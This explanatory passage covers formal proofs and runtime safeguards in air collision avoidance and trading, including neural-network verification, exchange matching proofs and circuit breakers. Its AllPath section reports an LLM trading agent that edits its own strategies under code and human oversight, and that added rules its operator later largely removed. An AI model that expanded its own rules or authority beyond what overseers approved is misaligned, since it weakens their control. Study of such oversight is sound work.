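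In the last case, the aircraft has lost 200 feet and is descending at 80 feet per second before the pilot starts to climb. Jeannin and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic. Much reasonable advice counts as unsafe if a proof allows for such a pilot, but a proof that excludes this behavior doesn't apply if a pilot does respond this way.

### How often the table's advice fell outside the safe region

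In a first comparison, published in 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters in a 2014 version of the table. The first advice fell outside the safe region in 44,306 of them. That is 1.0%, although the paper reports 1.2%. In 32,782 of these encounters, some other advice would have been safe. In the remaining 11,524, the intruder was already too close for any advice to work.

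In one encounter, advice from ACAS X causes a near collision. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. If both continue this way, the climbing aircraft gains 660 feet, the intruder loses 500, and the climbing aircraft passes 560 feet above the intruder. But the advice in the table is not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains only about 68 more feet, and the intruder passes about 32 feet above it.

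When Jeannin and colleagues presented such results, ACAS X engineers objected that the first advice does not have to be safe for the whole encounter. The system can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later, and often starts with mild advice to avoid disturbing pilots. The team therefore defined advice as "safeable" if it is safe or later advice can still make it safe.

They then tested the next version of the table on ten machines for about eight days. They checked about 196 billion entries against the original condition, and about 15 billion failed even though safe advice existed. Only 32 million to 899 million entries failed the safeable condition, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of these entries, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and coming down faster. The table said to keep descending. Even the strongest later instruction to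 descend would not have avoided the intruder, but an immediate climb would have.

These counts are not collision rates, because many entries describe encounters that rarely happen and some advice that fails the conditions is safe. Passing the comparison would not prove a table safe either, because the comparison tested only the entries, not the blended scores between them, and assumed that ACAS X knew exactly where both aircraft were.

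### What Reluplex proved about the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can direct a drone to turn. Its table is also large, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in much less memory. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), each network has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. *Prophecy* (2025) lists the five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

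Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once an engineer knows which neurons pass on zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which computers handle well. But 300 neurons with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most of them. It solves the linear part first and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls lazy splitting. The solver also calculates limits on each neuron's total. If the total must lie between −3 and −1 for every input under consideration, the neuron always passes on zero, so the solver never has to split it.

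One property is that the network does not select "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The solver searches this range of inputs for an exception, meaning an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties, four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Each tool had 116 seconds per check.

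### Why a verified network can still let aircraft collide

Suppose a network alternates between weak left and weak right turns as an intruder approaches. It satisfies the property because it never outputs "clear of conflict", but the drone flies almost straight into the other aircraft. The property doesn't ensure separation because it covers only one decision in a series. Each turn changes the positions that the network receives next, and engineers call this feedback a closed loop.

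In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer applied closed-loop verification to networks modelled on ACAS X. They divided the possible positions into small cells and used tools such as Reluplex to find every piece of advice a network could give within each cell. They then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go next and repeated the process. They proved some networks safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within certain limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those limits.

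In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the ACAS Xu prototype, whose neural networks Reluplex had analysed five years earlier, and found it unsafe. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, all of which favoured the system. Working backwards from collisions, they still found encounters in which the drone followed the networks' advice and collided with the intruder.

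The competition's 186 ACAS Xu checks in 2026 still concerned single decisions. They are useful for comparing the speed of verification tools, but completing them all does not prove that two drones will not collide.

Other researchers limit how much depends on the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks. A designer might, for instance, keep the original table's entries for inputs where the network is unreliable. This uses more memory than the network alone but less than the full table.

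### NASA's comparison of 1,620 designs

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection. NASA also used formal verification to study an earlier layer, by asking whether controllers on the ground or equipment on board should keep aircraft separated. Mattarei, Cimatti and colleagues compared ways of dividing this work in early designs for the next American air traffic control system. They combined model checking with fault trees, diagrams of the component failures that could together cause an accident. According to slides by Mattarei, the aim was to partially order the designs by safety. The order is partial because one design may be safer after a radio failure and another after the loss of a ground computer.

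The number of designs grows quickly with the number of decisions. Five decisions with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 designs from only 20 components. NASA's choices gave more than 20,000 designs. In *Model Checking at Scale*, Gario, Cimatti and colleagues (2016) used a program to build the models from components, each with a contract specifying its assumptions and guarantees. They exhaustively analysed the 1,620 designs that mattered most to NASA.

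NASA's designers validated the results, which included both known and previously unknown problems. Finding the known problems was useful too, because models that missed them would have deserved little confidence. *More Scalable LTL Model Checking via Discovering Design-Space Dependencies (D3)* later repeated the checks on the 1,620 models up to 9.4 times faster by skipping checks whose answers followed from others.

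Such a study can show which designs leave nobody responsible for two aircraft after a failure, but showing that a particular turn is wide enough takes a hybrid model. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* examined a single design, the Automated Airspace Concept, in more depth. This design has three levels for detecting and resolving conflicts. Before development went any further, the researchers looked for catastrophic flaws in how its components cooperate.

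### NASA's verified detect-and-avoid software

A drone's remote pilot cannot look out of a cockpit window for other aircraft. NASA's DAIDALUS software helps by predicting whether the drone will come too close to another aircraft and showing the pilot which headings, speeds and altitudes would keep them apart.

NASA researchers wrote the algorithms in a formal language and proved their properties with the PVS theorem prover. One such property is that the algorithm predicts a conflict exactly when one would occur if both aircraft kept their present speed and direction. This rules out both missed conflicts and false alarms, but only for aircraft that fly straight. If the other aircraft turns, a safe heading may become dangerous, so the software has to keep recalculating.

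Programmers can introduce errors when they turn a correct algorithm into code, so the researchers ran the finished software and the formal model on the same encounters and compared the results.

### Pilots, sensors and third aircraft

The ACAS X proofs allow for pilots who respond slowly, but they assume that pilots follow the system's instructions, so they would not have covered the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, who descended when TCAS told them to climb. An earlier proof about TCAS assumed even more, including much of what a passenger would want proved. According to Jeannin and colleagues, it assumed that the system would tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend.

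The intruder's pilot has even less freedom in their own model, where the intruder flies straight and climbs or descends at a constant rate. The 2021 work on ACAS X games instead lets the two pilots decide independently. This is closer to real encounters, where both crews may react at once.

The assumption of perfect sensors matters because the vertical margin in the ACAS X theorem is only 100 feet. The helicopter in the Washington collision probably had an altitude error of about that size. Engineers can allow for such an error by proving a larger separation. In the example of the two level aircraft, a margin of 200 feet instead of 100 raises the warning time needed from 5.6 to 9.6 seconds. ACAS X would then have to alert pilots earlier and more often.

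Proofs about pairs of aircraft do not cover a climb that takes an aircraft safely over one intruder and into the path of another. The only ACAS X advice that Jeannin and colleagues' model cannot represent is the instruction to level off when several aircraft are close. The proofs for larger groups cover only aircraft that all run the same controller, so they do not apply to an airliner that meets a light aircraft and a drone at the same time.

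### Which proofs influenced equipment in use

DAIDALUS has the clearest link to equipment in use. The American standard for detect-and-avoid systems on drones includes it as a reference implementation, so manufacturers can build on algorithms that have been proved correct.

The influence on ACAS X is harder to measure. The FAA paid for Jeannin and colleagues' work, and the team turned the failures it found into test encounters for the system's designers. But the designers had already found the fault in the "do not climb" example through simulation and were correcting it. The example still shows that the proof-based method finds real faults. The industry has since adopted performance standards for both the airliner and drone versions of ACAS X. The standardized drone version uses tables, so the much-studied neural networks remain a research prototype.

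The earlier manoeuvres have had less practical effect. Airliners still avoid last-minute collisions by climbing or descending, not by flying roundabouts.

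## What has been proved or checked about trading systems?

Trading has no agreed safety requirement like the minimum distance between aircraft, so what engineers can prove depends on which part of the market they examine. An exchange's matching rules are short and public, and researchers have proved that certain programs follow them. A firm can prove that its own algorithm stays within set limits, but not that it will make money. Nobody has proved that a live market as a whole is stable.

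### Three properties that settle every match

Most exchanges rank orders by price and then by arrival time, a rule known as price-time priority. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, showed that this rule and two others completely determine how an exchange must match orders:

- **Price-time priority:** an order trades only if every waiting order ahead of it trades in full.
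- **Positive spread:** after each step, every remaining buyer offers less than every remaining seller asks.
- **Conservation:** the program never loses, invents or alters an order.

In the order book from the first section, a buyer wanted 400 shares at up to £10.05. Seller B offered 200 shares and seller C 100, both at £10.02, and seller D offered 500 at £10.05. Each property rules out a different mistake:

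| Mistake | Property it breaks |
|---|---|
| The buyer gets 200 shares from B and 200 from D, and C gets nothing | Price-time priority |
| The buyer gets 300 shares from B and C and waits for the last 100, although D is still selling at £10.05 | Positive spread |
| D sells 100 shares, but the book still lists D with 500 | Conservation |

The only result that satisfies all three properties is 200 shares from B, 100 from C and 100 from D. Garg and Sarswat proved that there is only one such result for any sequence of orders, so two programs that both have the three properties always make the same matches. The properties do not determine the price of each trade, which may lie anywhere between the two traders' limits.

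They then wrote a matching program and used Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the program has all three properties. Because one program has all three, the properties do not contradict each other. Nobody had shown this for the rules that exchanges and regulators write in ordinary language. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) points out that regulators' guidelines are also usually incomplete as specifications.

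An exchange could run the verified program, or a regulator could feed the program an exchange's recorded orders and compare the results with the recorded trades. Because only one set of matches is correct, any difference means the exchange violated a property or kept faulty records. Traders may not notice such mistakes, since each sees only part of the market. The SEC once fined the New York Stock Exchange after one of its markets, NYSE Arca, failed to execute certain trades as its rules required.

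The original checker would have needed a few days to check ten million orders, about as many as a very busy product might receive in one day. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) cut this to under two minutes on randomly generated orders by storing the orders in search trees instead of lists. This was harder than they expected because Coq's standard library lacked important guarantees about those trees, which they had to prove themselves.

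The checker takes each order's arrival time as given. If an exchange's equipment delayed one firm's order by a millisecond before timestamping it, the checker would report nothing wrong, even though fast traders compete over much shorter delays.

### What the checker found at a real exchange

Some exchanges also hold call auctions, in which they collect orders for a fixed period and then match them all at one price. Using a single price can reduce the number of trades. Suppose two buyers will pay up to £12 and £8 for one share each, and two sellers want at least £11 and £7. Two trades are possible if the £12 buyer pays £11 and the £8 buyer pays £7, but any single price allows at most one. Regulators insist on a single price, so the specification requires the largest trading volume possible at one price.

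Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh (2021), in *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets*, proved in Coq that their program achieves this and respects price-time priority. Earlier work, *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (2020), dealt mainly with orders for a single share, which an exchange cannot partly fill. In a call auction, two correct programs may pair buyers and sellers differently, but each trader buys or sells the same number of shares under both. A regulator can therefore check an exchange by comparing each trader's total with the total from the verified program.

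The researchers obtained order and trade records from a prominent exchange that they do not name, and checked one day's auctions in its 100 largest stocks. The program reported violations in three of these stocks. In each case, the exchange had not matched an order to sell at any price, which should have been first in line. These were the only sell orders of that kind in the data, and the exchange did match the equivalent buy orders.

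Each of the three stocks also had an odd update in its records, with exactly the same price and time as the auction. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the exchange's system generated these updates under a rule they did not know about. When they removed the unmatched orders from the data, the violations disappeared. The checker had found a real difference between the exchange's trades and the specification, but the specification may have been at fault, and someone at the exchange would have to confirm which was wrong.

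### The UBS dark pool

A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display its orders. In January 2015, the SEC (2015) charged a subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS over its American dark pool. The pool had traded nearly 10.7 billion shares in a single quarter, according to the SEC order quoted in NYU Law's *Defendant Name*. UBS had let some customers place orders priced in fractions of a cent, which American rules prohibited, and had promoted this feature almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015) quotes the SEC's finding that the pool accepted hundreds of millions of these orders between 2008 and 2011.

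Suppose one trader is waiting to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00. Another arrives later, bids $10.0001 for the same number of shares, and goes to the front of the queue for only 10 cents more in total. The venue has still respected price-time priority, since $10.0001 is the better price. A checker for Garg and Sarswat's three properties would find no violation.

UBS had also kept certain orders placed by its own algorithms from trading with market makers or high-frequency firms. It took about 30 months to tell all customers about this feature. UBS paid more than $14.4 million without admitting or denying the findings. It said it had fixed the problems in mid-2012, according to Swissinfo's *SEC Pokes Hole in Argument It's Too Slow*.

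Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, used the affair to demonstrate Imandra, a verification tool sold by their company, Aesthetic Integration. They translated UBS's June 2015 public description of the venue into a model of about 800 lines, then wrote properties for the tool to check, including that no order priced in fractions of a cent ever remains in the order book.

Another property compares two situations that are identical in every restriction UBS had disclosed. If the best buyer and seller trade in only one of them, something undisclosed must be preventing the trade in the other. This makes it possible to search for a hidden restriction without knowing what it is.

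However, a model built from a public description cannot contain a feature that the description omits. Had Ignatovich and Passmore modelled an earlier filing that left out the shield, the property would have held in the model but not in the real venue. To find the shield, someone would have had to examine the venue's code or compare its trades with the model. Ignatovich and Passmore propose such comparisons, but outsiders cannot make them without the venue's secret orders. *Achieving Trust without Disclosure*, by Parkes, Thorpe and Li, considers how a dark pool could show that it keeps its promises without revealing those orders, which other traders could exploit.

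### A ranking that goes round in a circle

The most surprising result was in the 2015 description itself. It covered both ordinary orders and conditional ones, which the venue invites a trader to confirm when it finds a possible match. Ignatovich and Passmore read its ranking rules as follows:

- Orders rank by price and then by arrival time.
- Two conditional orders rank by price, then by size, with the larger first.
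- If an ordinary and a conditional order have the same price and arrival time, the ordinary one goes first.

Each rule seems reasonable. Now take three orders to buy at $10.00:

| Order | Kind | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ordinary | 300 | 09:30:02 |
| Y | Conditional | 500 | 09:30:02 |
| Z | Conditional | 200 | 09:30:01 |

X goes before Y because they arrived at the same time and X is ordinary. Y goes before Z because both are conditional and Y is larger. But Z goes before X because it arrived earlier. This ranking is not transitive, because a transitive ranking that puts X before Y and Y before Z must also put X before Z.

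If X ranks ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z, and Z ahead of X, a program that sorts orders by comparing neighbours would accept X, Y, Z as correctly sorted, but also Y, Z, X and Z, X, Y. Which trader went first could then depend on how the computer stored the orders. Plain price-time priority cannot produce this circular ranking if every order has its own arrival time.

Imandra found a counterexample within two seconds. In Imandra's published version of the analysis, the first counterexample included a negative share price, so the analysts added conditions to exclude impossible markets. The tool then found another counterexample.

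Ignatovich and Passmore did not see UBS's code or consult the bank, and they acknowledge that their reading of its description may differ from what UBS meant. If the real program kept conditional orders in a separate list, the circle might never arise. They found a fault in a plausible reading of the document, which customers had to rely on to understand the venue.

They also asked Imandra to prove that, other things being equal, an order with at least as good a price trades first. The proof failed because customers could choose a setting that kept some of their orders from trading at certain prices. This counterexample was probably not a fault, since the setting did what it was meant to do and the property needed an exception for it.

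Passmore and Ignatovich (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, argued for using formal verification throughout finance. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), who are outside the company, call the paper influential in *Double Auctions* and credit it with identifying several open problems. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System* (2020) lists Goldman Sachs among the tool's users, but this is the vendor's own statement and does not show how many faults the tool has prevented.

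### What a firm can prove about its own algorithm

In a 2016 talk, Passmore placed trading venues at the bottom of a stack of financial algorithms, with firms' trading algorithms higher up. His company had so far worked mainly on venues, according to *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*. A firm can also prove useful properties of its own programs because it has the code.

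A limit on order size is among the easiest properties to prove. If one function rejects every order over 1,000 shares, the proof only has to show that no other part of the program can send an order.

A firm may also want to prove that it never trades with itself, since such trades make a share look more popular than it is. Let b be the highest price among the firm's own buy orders and s the lowest among its own sell orders. The firm cannot trade with itself as long as b < s, which its program can guarantee:

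- It sends a buy order at price p only if p < s.
- It sends a sell order at price p only if p > b.
- When an order trades or the firm cancels it, b can only fall and s can only rise.

The proof is short, but it depends on which orders the program treats as open. Suppose the program asks to cancel an order to sell at £10.02, then sends an order to buy at £10.03. If the buy order reaches the exchange before the cancellation, the firm trades with itself. So the program must treat the sell order as open until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

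The proof also covers only the programs that share this check. UBS's venue let customers prevent trades between their own orders, which it identified by client number. In Imandra's model, two desks at the same firm with different client numbers could still trade with each other.

Profit is different because it depends on what other traders do. Suppose an algorithm buys 100 shares at £10 each, and then every other buyer leaves the market. If the model allows this, a model checker will report it as a counterexample to "the algorithm never loses money". An engineer could exclude this case by assuming that someone will pay £10.10 a share within the hour. The algorithm would then make 10p a share in the model, but the assumption would still need evidence.

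The firm can still prove a limit on its losses. An algorithm that spends at most £1 million a day, and sells only shares it owns, cannot lose more than £1 million on that day's purchases. No such limit applies if it sells borrowed shares, because it must buy them back later and their price can rise without limit.

### AllPath, an agent that rewrites its own rules

Those proofs assume that the program stays the same. AllPath, a trading agent that runs on language models, reviews its own trades every night and proposes changes to its strategies. Zhang and Li's *AllPath* (2026) describes its operation from 11 August to 2 October 2026. The agent traded American shares and options at live prices in a paper account, which used no real money. A second account tracked the operator's real holdings but could not place orders.

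Zhang and Li divide the checking among code, the agent and a person. The code limits the value of each order and the number of trades a day. It also rejects a change if the strategy has been edited since the agent read it, or if the change would give the agent more authority. The agent's nightly review can read data and propose changes, but it cannot place orders or approve anything. Zhang, the person, judges whether a proposal makes sense. Zhang and Li call all this verification, but none of it is formal verification, because nobody proved that the code's checks were correct.

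For the first two and a half weeks, every change needed Zhang's approval. After that, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks, while changes that came out of Zhang's conversations with the agent still needed approval:

| Source of the change | Approval | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, to 27 August | Person | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
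| Nightly review, after 27 August | Code only | 56 | All took effect |
| Conversation, after 27 August | Person | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

The code's checks rejected none of the 119 proposals, but they could still be useful because the changes they guard against may be rare. If about 5% of the agent's automatic changes were of a kind the checks would reject, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in a run of 56.

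In August, Zhang vetoed two proposals after disagreeing with the agent about the market. Share prices had risen above the levels at which the agent planned to buy, so it proposed buying near the current price. Zhang expected semiconductor shares to fall and preferred to wait. Zhang and Li do not report the account's return, and a few weeks of results would not have been enough to tell whether Zhang or the agent was right.

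The agent also found a real fault. One strategy limited a holding to "12", meaning 12% of the account, but the program recorded holdings as fractions, so it read the limit as 1,200% and the limit never took effect. In its nightly review, the agent noticed the error and proposed a correction, which Zhang approved. A formal proof that the agent obeyed the limit as written would have succeeded without revealing the error.

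Zhang found other faults by hand after every check had missed them. Four strategies went unmonitored for days, with their instructions to sell after a price fall switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. In another case, the broker's system replied without an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as sent although they had never existed.

Human review also continued after approval became automatic, but it happened after the agent had added a rule. Zhang removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent added on its own, half of them within about eight days. Removal does not prove that a rule was bad, but if it was, eight days is a long time to trade real money on it.

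One deployment provides very little evidence of how well such checks work in general. A single person operated AllPath, judged its proposals and co-wrote the paper. The two approval policies ran one after the other in different market conditions, so the trial cannot show which was safer. A safeguard that would have restored human approval after large losses was never triggered. The orders were simulated, so other traders could not react to them, and the trial did not test AllPath as part of a multi-agent system.

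### Why nobody has proved a market stable

A proof about a whole market would need a model of everyone who might trade in it. In the earlier example, five funds each sell when the price falls to a set limit. If the limits are £3 apart, from £97 down to £85, the selling stops after the first sale, at £94.50. An engineer who knew all five limits could prove this.

Now a sixth fund joins the market with a limit of £95. It sells at £94.50 and lowers the price to £92, which causes the fund with the £94 limit to sell. The remaining funds then sell too, and the price ends at £82. The proof was correct for five funds, but it no longer applies to this market. In practice, firms keep their limits secret and can change them at any time.

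Engineers could try to do without knowing how other traders will behave by assuming the worst, as Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry did when they treated the other aircraft as an opponent. Their method worked because physics limits how fast an aircraft can turn or change speed. Traders, however, can cancel every offer to buy within a fraction of a second. If the model allows that, one large sale can cause a crash from almost any starting point, so the proof fails.

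Traders also respond to the assumptions in a proof. If engineers proved that a market would stay stable as long as certain funds did not sell, another trader could profit by betting on a fall and then pushing the price down until those funds had to sell. Learning agents could also herd or collude in ways that even their owners might not predict.

Even with a perfect model, engineers would need a specification of stability, and the obvious candidates all have problems:

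| Possible specification | Problem |
|---|---|
| The price never falls by more than 10% in five minutes | It forbids a justified fall after bad news |
| The price stays close to what the share is worth | Nobody knows exactly what the share is worth |
| Someone is always offering to buy | An offer of a penny is enough to satisfy it |

In the Flash Crash, some shares sold at market makers' quotes of a penny. A verified matching program would have made the same trades, because they followed from the orders in the book. Passmore's *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (2017) attributes flash crashes to the way trading algorithms depend on one another, which a proof about the matching program does not cover.

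Separation between aircraft is much easier to specify. It is a distance that radar can measure, and both crews want to maintain it. In trading, a buyer and a seller want different prices, and an investor who needs to sell quickly may welcome a trade that makes the market less stable for everyone else.

Some gaps in specification can be closed with more work. In 2021, Natarajan and colleagues complained that the rules for continuous trading were too vague to verify, and a year later Garg and Sarswat reduced them to three properties. This was possible because exchanges already agreed on roughly what matching should achieve. Before anyone could write a specification for the market as a whole, people would have to agree on how much prices should be allowed to move and who should have to buy when nobody wants to.

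## What limits the damage when testing and proof miss a fault?

Both sectors also use safeguards that act while the agents are running. These safeguards must detect that an agent has gone wrong early enough to act and must have a safe response available, but they don't need to diagnose the cause.

### A simple monitor for a complicated agent

One way to limit the damage is run-time assurance. A complex component, such as a neural network, normally controls the drone. A much simpler monitor watches the drone and hands control to a fallback if the drone breaks a stated condition. The fallback might be a plain autopilot that turns away from other traffic. It can waste time and fuel, because it only has to keep the drone safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

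The engineers never have to verify the network. Call a situation recoverable if the fallback can keep the drone safe from there. They prove three statements:

1. The drone starts in a recoverable situation.
2. If the monitor leaves the network in charge, the drone will still be in a recoverable situation at the next check, whatever the network does until then.
3. From any recoverable situation, the fallback keeps the drone safe.

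If the monitor can't guarantee that the next check will come in time, it switches to the fallback immediately, while recovery is still possible. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry applied much the same reasoning to aircraft, allowing any manoeuvre outside the losing region but only one on its boundary.

The US Air Force has used a version of the idea since 2014, with the pilot as the complex component. Computers on its F-16 fighters compare the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot faints and the aircraft heads for the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved several pilots. It waits until the last safe moment to intervene because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off equipment that kept interrupting them.

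### Enough time to switch

Run-time assurance works only if

detection time + switching time < time to harm

The time to harm ends at the last moment when the fallback would still work, which comes before the harm itself.

Two airliners flying head-on at the same height might be 30 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other. In the earlier ACAS X example, a climb had to begin at least 5.6 seconds before that point, which leaves 24.4 seconds to start one. If TCAS needs 2 seconds to confirm the threat and the pilot needs 5 to respond, the climb begins after 7 seconds, which is early enough to work.

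If TCAS has failed, a controller has to step in. The radar picture may take 12 seconds to refresh. The controller needs perhaps 10 seconds to notice the conflict and choose an instruction and 8 to give it, and the pilot again needs 5. The total is 35 seconds, which is too long even for two aircraft that start 8 nautical miles apart, because at a closing speed of 960 knots they would meet in 30 seconds.

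A runaway trading algorithm does harm gradually, so its owner has to decide how much loss is tolerable. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm willing to lose $5 million has about half a minute to stop the program. If its staff take three and a half minutes to notice the problem, reach someone with authority and shut the program down, the firm loses about $35 million. An automatic check on each order takes a tiny fraction of a second. Knight's unwanted holdings grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit of $2 million on those holdings would have stopped the program almost immediately.

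A monitor can detect only the conditions that engineers have specified. Engineers also have to choose how sensitive to make it, because a monitor that acts early interrupts many harmless flights or trades, while the fallback may no longer work if the monitor acts late. The monitor also needs a separate source of data, since it will miss an altimeter fault if it relies on the same altimeter as the autopilot.

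Agents that run on language models can have a similar safeguard. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of "execution boundaries", which separate a model's variable reasoning from the fixed rules that govern what the system does. For example, the model might propose any order, but ordinary code would reject one that exceeded the firm's limit. The consortium's members, who are experts from finance, technology and universities, thought that firms already had many of the techniques they needed.

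### Layers of protection in the air

In air traffic control, several safeguards protect against two aircraft coming too close. The controller is meant to keep them apart. If the controller misses a conflict, conflict alert software on the ground projects the radar tracks up to about two minutes ahead and warns the controller. If that also fails, TCAS, which works without any ground equipment, tells the pilots directly what to do.

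On the night of the Überlingen collision, maintenance work on the equipment in Zurich weakened several of these safeguards at once. According to the German investigators, the work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The main telephone system was also out of service and the backup line was faulty, so the controller lost time trying to phone the airport about the delayed airliner. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and repeatedly tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

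One night's maintenance distracted the controller, weakened his warning system and prevented his colleagues from alerting him, although TCAS worked independently. Engineers therefore have to identify what the layers share, including power supplies, altitude reports and maintenance schedules.

### Why aviation lacks an easy fallback

A trading firm's fallback is to cancel its waiting orders and send no more. Stopping can leave the firm exposed if, for example, it has bought shares but not yet sold the futures that would protect it against a fall in price. But the firm can usually survive that exposure long enough to work out what happened.

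An aircraft has to keep flying, and the safest manoeuvre depends on the terrain, the weather, the fuel left and the other traffic. Near the ground there may be no safe descent, which is why TCAS gave the jet's pilots no instruction in the Washington collision. If a drone loses its radio link, it can follow a stored route home, but controllers need to know that route in advance so they can clear other aircraft out of the way.

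Defining a fallback is harder still for an AI agent that controls a whole sector of airspace. A human controller could take over, but would first have to learn where every aircraft is and what each crew has agreed to do. If that takes three minutes and the next conflict is two minutes away, the controller will be too late to prevent it. Engineers could require every instruction from the agent to leave all aircraft free of conflict for at least five minutes without further instructions. The controller would then have time to take over, although the sector would probably handle fewer aircraft.

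### Limits on orders before they reach the exchange

The main American rule on trading limits is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. It must control these checks itself and review them every year. Each broker chooses the numerical thresholds for these checks.

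A limit on the size of each order and a limit on total exposure catch different faults. Suppose a broker rejects any order over 10,000 shares and any order that would take its exposure above $50 million. The first limit stops a trader who types 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000. It doesn't stop a program that keeps sending orders for 100 shares, as Knight's did, but the second limit eventually will.

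Controls that block part of a mistaken order can still let a large amount through. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion order by mistake. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell the shares over the rest of the day, and it had sold $1.4 billion of them across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up warning, which the system did not require the trader to read in full.

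Limits at each firm also cannot prevent a chain of sales like the one among the five funds in the earlier example, because every fund sold only shares it owned and none of the orders was a mistake.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges can see trades from every firm, so they can respond to the price itself. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. Smaller companies and cheaper shares have wider bands.

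If a share has averaged $40, it can trade only between $38 and $42. If sellers are offering it at $38 and nobody buys for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. These limits prevent sales at a penny but not a steady decline, because they move with the average. A share that fell by 4% every five minutes would lose 39% in an hour without reaching the lower limit.

Another rule stops the whole market. It dates from after the crash of October 1987, and its present thresholds took effect in 2013:

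| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts do not apply from 3:25 pm, shortly before the market closes. A halt delays further harm but does not make anyone detect a fault sooner. Traders can use the pause to look for mistakes, raise cash and enter new offers to buy.

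### What happened on 24 August 2015

American shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015 after a large fall in China. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its lowest, so the market-wide halt did not apply. The price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, according to the SEC's staff.

Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund trades at $98 and its holdings are worth $100, a firm can profit by buying the fund and selling the holdings. But if some of the holdings have stopped trading, the firm can't sell them and doesn't know what they are worth. It may offer only $85 for the fund, or make no offer. The fund's price then falls until it reaches its own band, and trading in the fund pauses as well.

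One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell 26% that morning, several times as far as the index. The bands were only partly to blame, because many shares on the New York Stock Exchange had also opened late. But each pause removed information that firms needed to price other securities, so a rule that was sensible for one share worked badly when applied to hundreds. Exchanges later changed their reopening rules so that a paused share's permitted price range widens in steps until there are enough buyers.

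### What happened in March 2020

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic:

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

The market never triggered the 13% halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm, but its members had designed or operated the system they were judging. Closing prices do not show whether the halts helped either. Shares fell further after three of the halts and recovered somewhat after the fourth, but nobody can know how they would have moved without a halt.

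### Do halts make people sell sooner?

An investor who expects a trading halt may hurry to sell before it starts. If enough investors do so, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, models this effect. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their holdings before a possible halt because they couldn't do so during one, which lowers prices and makes a halt more likely.

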